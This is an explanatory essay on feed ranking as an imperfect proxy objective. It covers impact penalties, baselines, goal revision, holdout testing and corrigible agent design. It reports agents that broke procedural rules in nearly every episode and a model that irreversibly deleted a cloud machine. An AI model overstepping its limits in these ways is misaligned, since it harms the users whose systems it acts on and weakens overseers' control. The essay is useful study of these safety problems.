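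People who used both sites may also have shifted some of their time from Facebook to X. Among participants who hadn't used X before the study, time on Facebook did not change significantly. If people did switch, the industry as a whole would lose less than Facebook's figures alone suggest.

### Every added signal is another proxy

One objection is that adding a classifier's score to the ranking doesn't solve the problem, because the score is itself only a proxy for safety. If the ranking optimises heavily for that score, it will promote some unsafe posts that the classifier rates as safe. For example, a harasser can drop the insults and write, "I wonder where she lives these days," which Perspective might well score highly for curiosity.

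Two rankings in the Challenge introduced a new omission. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* were designed to inform people and to reduce hostility between parties, but neither included a term for whether people liked the result. Users' experience got worse under both.

The objection shows that adding signals can't fully solve the problem, but imperfect signals can still help. In the four-factor feed, optimizing for three of the factors raised the feed's value above its starting point, while optimizing for only two lowered it. A rough measure of safety is usually better than giving safety no weight. Using signals that fail in different ways also helps, because one can catch what another misses. A harasser who fools the text classifier may still attract reports, and a post that collects angry replies may do badly in surveys.

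How strongly a system optimizes for its objective also matters. The Challenge's rankings could only reorder or replace a few dozen posts at a time, and creators had no reason to adapt to an experiment that reached a few thousand people. A company that used the same formula in every feed would have to keep checking the classifier against new human judgements, because creators would soon change their posts in response.

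### Who decides what counts as harm

Most people would agree that a feed should not promote threats, but political effects are harder to agree on. The Challenge's formula ranks posts lower for moral outrage, and a post about police beating a prisoner may express a lot of it. *Challenging Stereotypes* left out strongly partisan posts from either end of the political spectrum. Excluding both ends still favours the centre, and people who wanted to abolish slavery were once far from the centre.

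Stray and colleagues answer that they want to make conflict more constructive, not end it or force agreement. This is a reasonable aim, and affective polarisation is a better target than opinions on policy because lowering it doesn't require anyone to change sides. Choosing that target is still a value judgement, since a group that has good reason to be angry with a party may see no benefit in feeling warmer towards it.

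Leaving political effects out of the ranking isn't neutral either, because an engagement feed already favours some kinds of politics, as the rightward shift on X showed. Whoever sets the weights is responsible for that effect, whether or not they intended it.

Letting users set their own weights avoids some of the difficulty. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* favors this approach, partly because a company or government could use the same tool to impose its values on everyone. But one user's settings can't protect another person from a mob. A sensible system would set common rules for harm to other people and let users choose the rest.

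An overall shift in users' opinions to the left or right doesn't fit either category. To correct it, a platform would have to decide what the political balance of those opinions ought to be, and few people would trust any company to do that. The platform would probably do better to measure the shift and publish the result than to add a term for it to the ranking score.

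## Limiting side effects and revising the goal

A harm classifier can only protect against harms that someone has identified. An impact penalty is meant to cover effects that nobody has listed. It penalizes a system for changing its surroundings, so designers don't have to specify which changes are bad. People can also let a system pursue an incomplete goal for a while, look at the results, and then revise the goal.

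### A charge for changing things

One well-known impact penalty is attainable utility preservation. Besides its task, the system gets a set of other goals, which can be random. For each action, it estimates how well it could still achieve those goals afterwards, and how well it could achieve them if it did nothing instead. The average difference is the penalty:

penalised reward = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

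R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s. Qᵢ is the best score the system could still get on goal i after that action, n is the number of goals, and λ sets how heavily change counts.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for carrying a box straight through a vase and 0.95 points for going around it (the numbers are invented). It also has two random goals, one that involves moving the vase and another that involves reaching the door.

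| Action | Best score on vase goal | Best score on door goal | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Go through the vase | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Go around it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

If λ is 0.2, going through the vase scores 0.90 and going around it scores 0.94, so the robot goes around. If λ is 0.05, going through scores higher and the robot breaks the vase. If λ is above 19, the penalty exceeds the reward even on the careful route, so the robot stays where it is. Getting closer to the door adds to the penalty although it damages nothing, because the formula penalizes gains and losses alike.

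*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested this penalty in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent moves around the grid and earns points for a task, such as building grey cells in marked places. Its reward doesn't depend on the green cells that are also on the grid. The researchers measured side effects by how much the final green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent.

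The table compares the penalised agent with one that used the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% |
| Build grey cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |

Software generated the agent's one extra goal from random exploration of the game, with no information that green cells mattered. Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal was enough because destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve. They couldn't explain why four or eight goals worked less well. They also tested the agents on the levels used in training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

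A cruder penalty, based on the number of cells that differed from the start, protected the green cells better on two of the tasks. But the agent earned less reward with it, and usually earned none when yellow cells kept appearing.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) had proposed a related measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They score every possible state of the world by how easily the agent can reach it, from 1 for the state it is in to 0 for one it can never reach. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline. If an action puts 20 of 100 easily reached states permanently out of reach, the penalty is about 0.2. Testing only whether the agent could restore the baseline would give the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability penalizes only lost options, whereas attainable utility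 preservation also penalizes new ones. Relative reachability is hard to use in a large world because the number of pairs of states grows with the square of the number of states, and SafeLife has billions of states.

### From game grids to working agents

When Turner and colleagues made their penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the useful range of the penalty's strength, λ, can be very narrow. If a designer lowers λ step by step until the agent starts to act, the agent may jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents by using the scores of several evaluators and adjusting the penalty's strength as violations occur. This adjustment requires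 somebody to notice each violation soon after it happens.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced the game, called side effects a large and unsolved problem, and they now occur in software that people might use. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), researchers gave language models tasks on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine and could not undo the deletion. An impact penalty suits this case well, since deleting a machine removes many later options. An ordinary penalty may be enough where people can list the harms and write rules against them in advance. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained only on outcomes broke rules such as "read before you change something" in nearly every episode, and that penalising violations nearly eliminated them while task success stayed high.

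Feeds are a harder case because, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes, attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. A feed that helps a mob drive someone from her home can still maximise likes, shares or watch time the next day, so the penalty might barely reflect the harm to her.

### What doing nothing means for a feed

Every impact penalty needs a baseline to measure change against, and Krakovna and colleagues show that a poor choice creates new problems. If the baseline is the world's starting state, a robot in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant has an incentive to take a dish away from a hungry customer, because the customer's eating it would be irreversible. A feed with that baseline would have an incentive to resist a change in public opinion that it had not caused.

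If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. In another of their examples, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks as it would have anyway. A feed rewarded for getting people to register to vote might likewise discourage them from voting.

Comparing each action with doing nothing for a single step avoids both problems, but the system must also project what happens later, or it will miss delayed damage. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. For example, a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash.

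A feed has to show something, so designers who want to penalise its side effects would have to choose a baseline to measure them against. Almost any feed has a large impact compared with a blank page. A chronological feed is a more natural baseline, but in Meta's 2020 trial it contained more untrustworthy posts than the ranked feed. If the baseline is yesterday's ranking, a feed that already polarises its users would not be penalised for continuing to do so.

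*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes between using a baseline to judge results and using it to restrain behaviour. A chronological feed works reasonably well as a baseline for judging results, as in the audit of Twitter, but that doesn't mean a ranking should stay as close to it as possible.

Small changes in ranking also alter what each person reads and writes next, so two versions of a feed soon differ in countless details. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such sensitive environments a penalty either stops the agent from acting or has to be too weak to prevent harm. They suggest comparing probabilities instead of particular histories. For a feed, that could mean comparing average hostility across a town and ignoring who saw which post. But then somebody has to choose to measure hostility, and the penalty no longer covers factors nobody has named.

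### When change is an improvement

A penalty on all change also discourages good change. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose software is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The software may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a larger amount of oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

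For the same reason, a ranking that made people 2 points warmer towards the other party would incur the same penalty as one that made them 2 points colder. Where hostility between the parties is already high, a feed designed to avoid changing it would help keep it high.

The penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) applies only to negative effects. This works when people agree which effects are negative, as they would about a broken vase, but it provides no way to decide whether a feed should be penalized for moving its users' policy opinions to the right.

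### Holding the omitted factors still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove what an ideal impact penalty would achieve. Suppose the system can't change any omitted factor, and the proxy weighs the included factors as people would, given the current level of the omitted ones:

proxy = total value, with every omitted factor fixed at its starting level

Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in total value (Proposition 2), because the two quantities are the same in every state the system can reach.

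In the earlier example, engagement and safety share a budget of 4, and value is 2 − e^(−w) − e^(−p). With engagement at 1 and safety at 3, the feed has used the whole budget. If safety must stay at 3, engagement can't rise above 1, so value stays at 1.58.

A feed that started at (1, 1) would have half its budget left. It could raise engagement to 3, which would increase value from 1.26 to 1.58. That is still below the best possible value, 1.73, because the rule also stops the feed from using any of the spare budget on safety.

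The proof gives no method for holding a factor constant when nobody knows that it matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the set of factors is large and unknown.

### Changing the goal along the way

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) suggests that impact penalties are also appropriate when a system can learn its true goal only after a delay. Until then, the system should stay able to pursue many plausible goals.

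In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method, people revise the goal at regular intervals. At (1, 3), a little more engagement adds 0.37 in value per unit of budget, while a little more safety adds 0.05. People should therefore set engagement as the feed's goal for now. By Theorem 3, if the goal contains the factors with the highest sensitivity (value added per unit of budget), a small enough increase in the proxy also increases total value, because the system takes resources only from factors whose sensitivity is lower at that moment.

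People can keep gaining value by repeating this step (Proposition 4). In the example, engagement remains the right goal until the feed reaches (2, 2), where both sensitivities are 0.14. If people stop the feed there, value will have risen from 1.58 to 1.73.

The guarantee depends on three conditions. One is that the system doesn't waste resources, meaning that it lowers an omitted factor only as far as the proxy's gain requires. An engagement score doesn't prevent waste, because it would still go up if a feed lowered safety by 10 to raise engagement by 0.01. For example, a feed could promote a false rumour that holds readers for a few extra seconds but may start a riot. Proposition 3 shows that if people must guard against the worst wasteful system, the best they can do is switch it off immediately.

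The world must also change little between reviews. The table shows what people would find at their first review if the feed started at (1, 3), where value is 1.58.

| Rise in engagement before the first review | Engagement and safety | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5, 2.5 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 2, 2 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 4, 0 | 0.98 |

With a rise of 2, people would find safety too low and make it the new goal. If safety then rose by 2 before the next review, the feed would be back where it began. This cycle could repeat forever without any lasting gain.

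Finally, people have to see the current state. Suppose engagement rises by 0.5 a month, but the safety figures are always six months old. After four months, engagement is at 3 and people still believe that safety is at 3. The two sensitivities look equal to them for the first time, so they stop the feed. But safety has already fallen to 1, and the whole gain is gone.

Proposition 5 shows that combining goal revision with holding factors constant guarantees the best outcome, which neither method does alone. At each step, the goal contains the most and the least sensitive factors, and the system holds everything else constant. In the feed that starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, people first let the system trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, which raises total value from 16 to 18. The system then trades well-being for quality until those are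 also at 5, and the total reaches its maximum of 20.

Adding community well-being to the goal in the second step is harder than it looks. The designers had left it out because it was extremely hard to measure. Revising a goal spreads out the work of measuring what people care about but doesn't eliminate it.

### Holdout groups and slower releases

Platforms already have some of the tools this requires. One is the holdout group, a set of users who keep an old version of a feed after everyone else has moved to the new one, so the company can keep comparing the two groups. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities said about such tests at a workshop. Typical experiments last between 3 days and 3 months. At least seven platforms run some longer tests of single features, but long holdouts cost a lot to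 maintain, so companies usually reserve them for their most important changes.

The experts thought that a long test rarely reverses the result of a short one. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision supported after two weeks matched the one supported after two months in 95% of cases. But changes to content quality are one exception.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook gave some users a ranking with fewer quality signals | Posts shown up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
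| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |

A company that decided after a month would have concluded that Facebook's quality signals reduced activity. These cases suggest that some conflicts between quality and engagement disappear with time, which is an argument for longer tests. But the table reports only business outcomes. To learn about an omitted factor such as harassment or hostility, the company would also have to survey the holdout group about it.

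According to Sigerson and colleagues, effects on how often people return to a social media service take around a month to reach half their final size. If they grow at a steadily slowing rate, a one-week test captures about 15% of the final effect. Nobody knows how long effects on polarisation take to reach that halfway point, but if it were five years, a three-month test would capture about 3% of the final effect.

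A holdout group can also reveal the combined effect of changes that are individually too small to detect. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Suppose a company adopts 500 changes, and each raises hostility by 0.001 standard deviations. No ordinary test would detect any of them, but a holdout group that missed all 500 would be half a standard deviation less hostile than other users. The comparison wouldn't show which changes were responsible.

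Effects on polarisation would still be hard to detect in time to act on them. Even if ranked feeds had caused all of the growth in polarisation in the United States, the difference between a holdout group and other users after a year would be no larger than about the margin of error in Meta's trial of some 23,000 Facebook users. Cutting that margin to a third would take nine times as many people, or roughly 200,000. A large platform could survey that many, but the comparison would still miss any effects that spread between the two groups.

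If a company released a new ranking one region at a time, neighbours would get it at the same time, and the company could compare their region with others before releasing it more widely. This would also slow the change down, as the guarantee in Proposition 4 requires. A test on a random 1% of users everywhere can't show how creators will adapt to a new ranking, because it gives them little reason to adapt.

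Holdouts can harm the users in them. Facebook left a group of users with weaker protection against clickbait for two years to measure the protection's value. When safety is at stake, a company can usually learn as much by withholding a new engagement feature as by withholding a safeguard.

### Who can stop the system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the system must not interfere with people changing its goal. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent with five objectives in strict order of priority. The first two are deferring to people and keeping its off switch working, the fourth is a version of attainable utility preservation, and the last is the task. The design's guarantees are theoretical, and Nayebi leaves open how to learn each objective accurately in practice.

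Colleagues with growth targets may resist changes to a feed, as Matt Motyl said the Reels team did at Meta. Revising the goal works only if the people who see the harm can change the ranking without those colleagues' permission. Outside audits could help because a company has a commercial reason not to look for harms it would then have to stop. Auditors would need access to holdout groups and records of ranking changes, since a single inspection shows how the feed works now but not how it has affected its users.

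Turning off an algorithmic feed doesn't necessarily undo its effects. In the model, people who have gone too far can make safety the goal and get back to (2, 2). But on X, the conservative accounts that people had followed while using the algorithmic feed stayed in their chronological feeds. A company that can't yet tell whether a feature polarises its users should prefer changes that are easy to reverse. For instance, it could test a new ranking of posts from accounts people already follow before recommending strangers to them.
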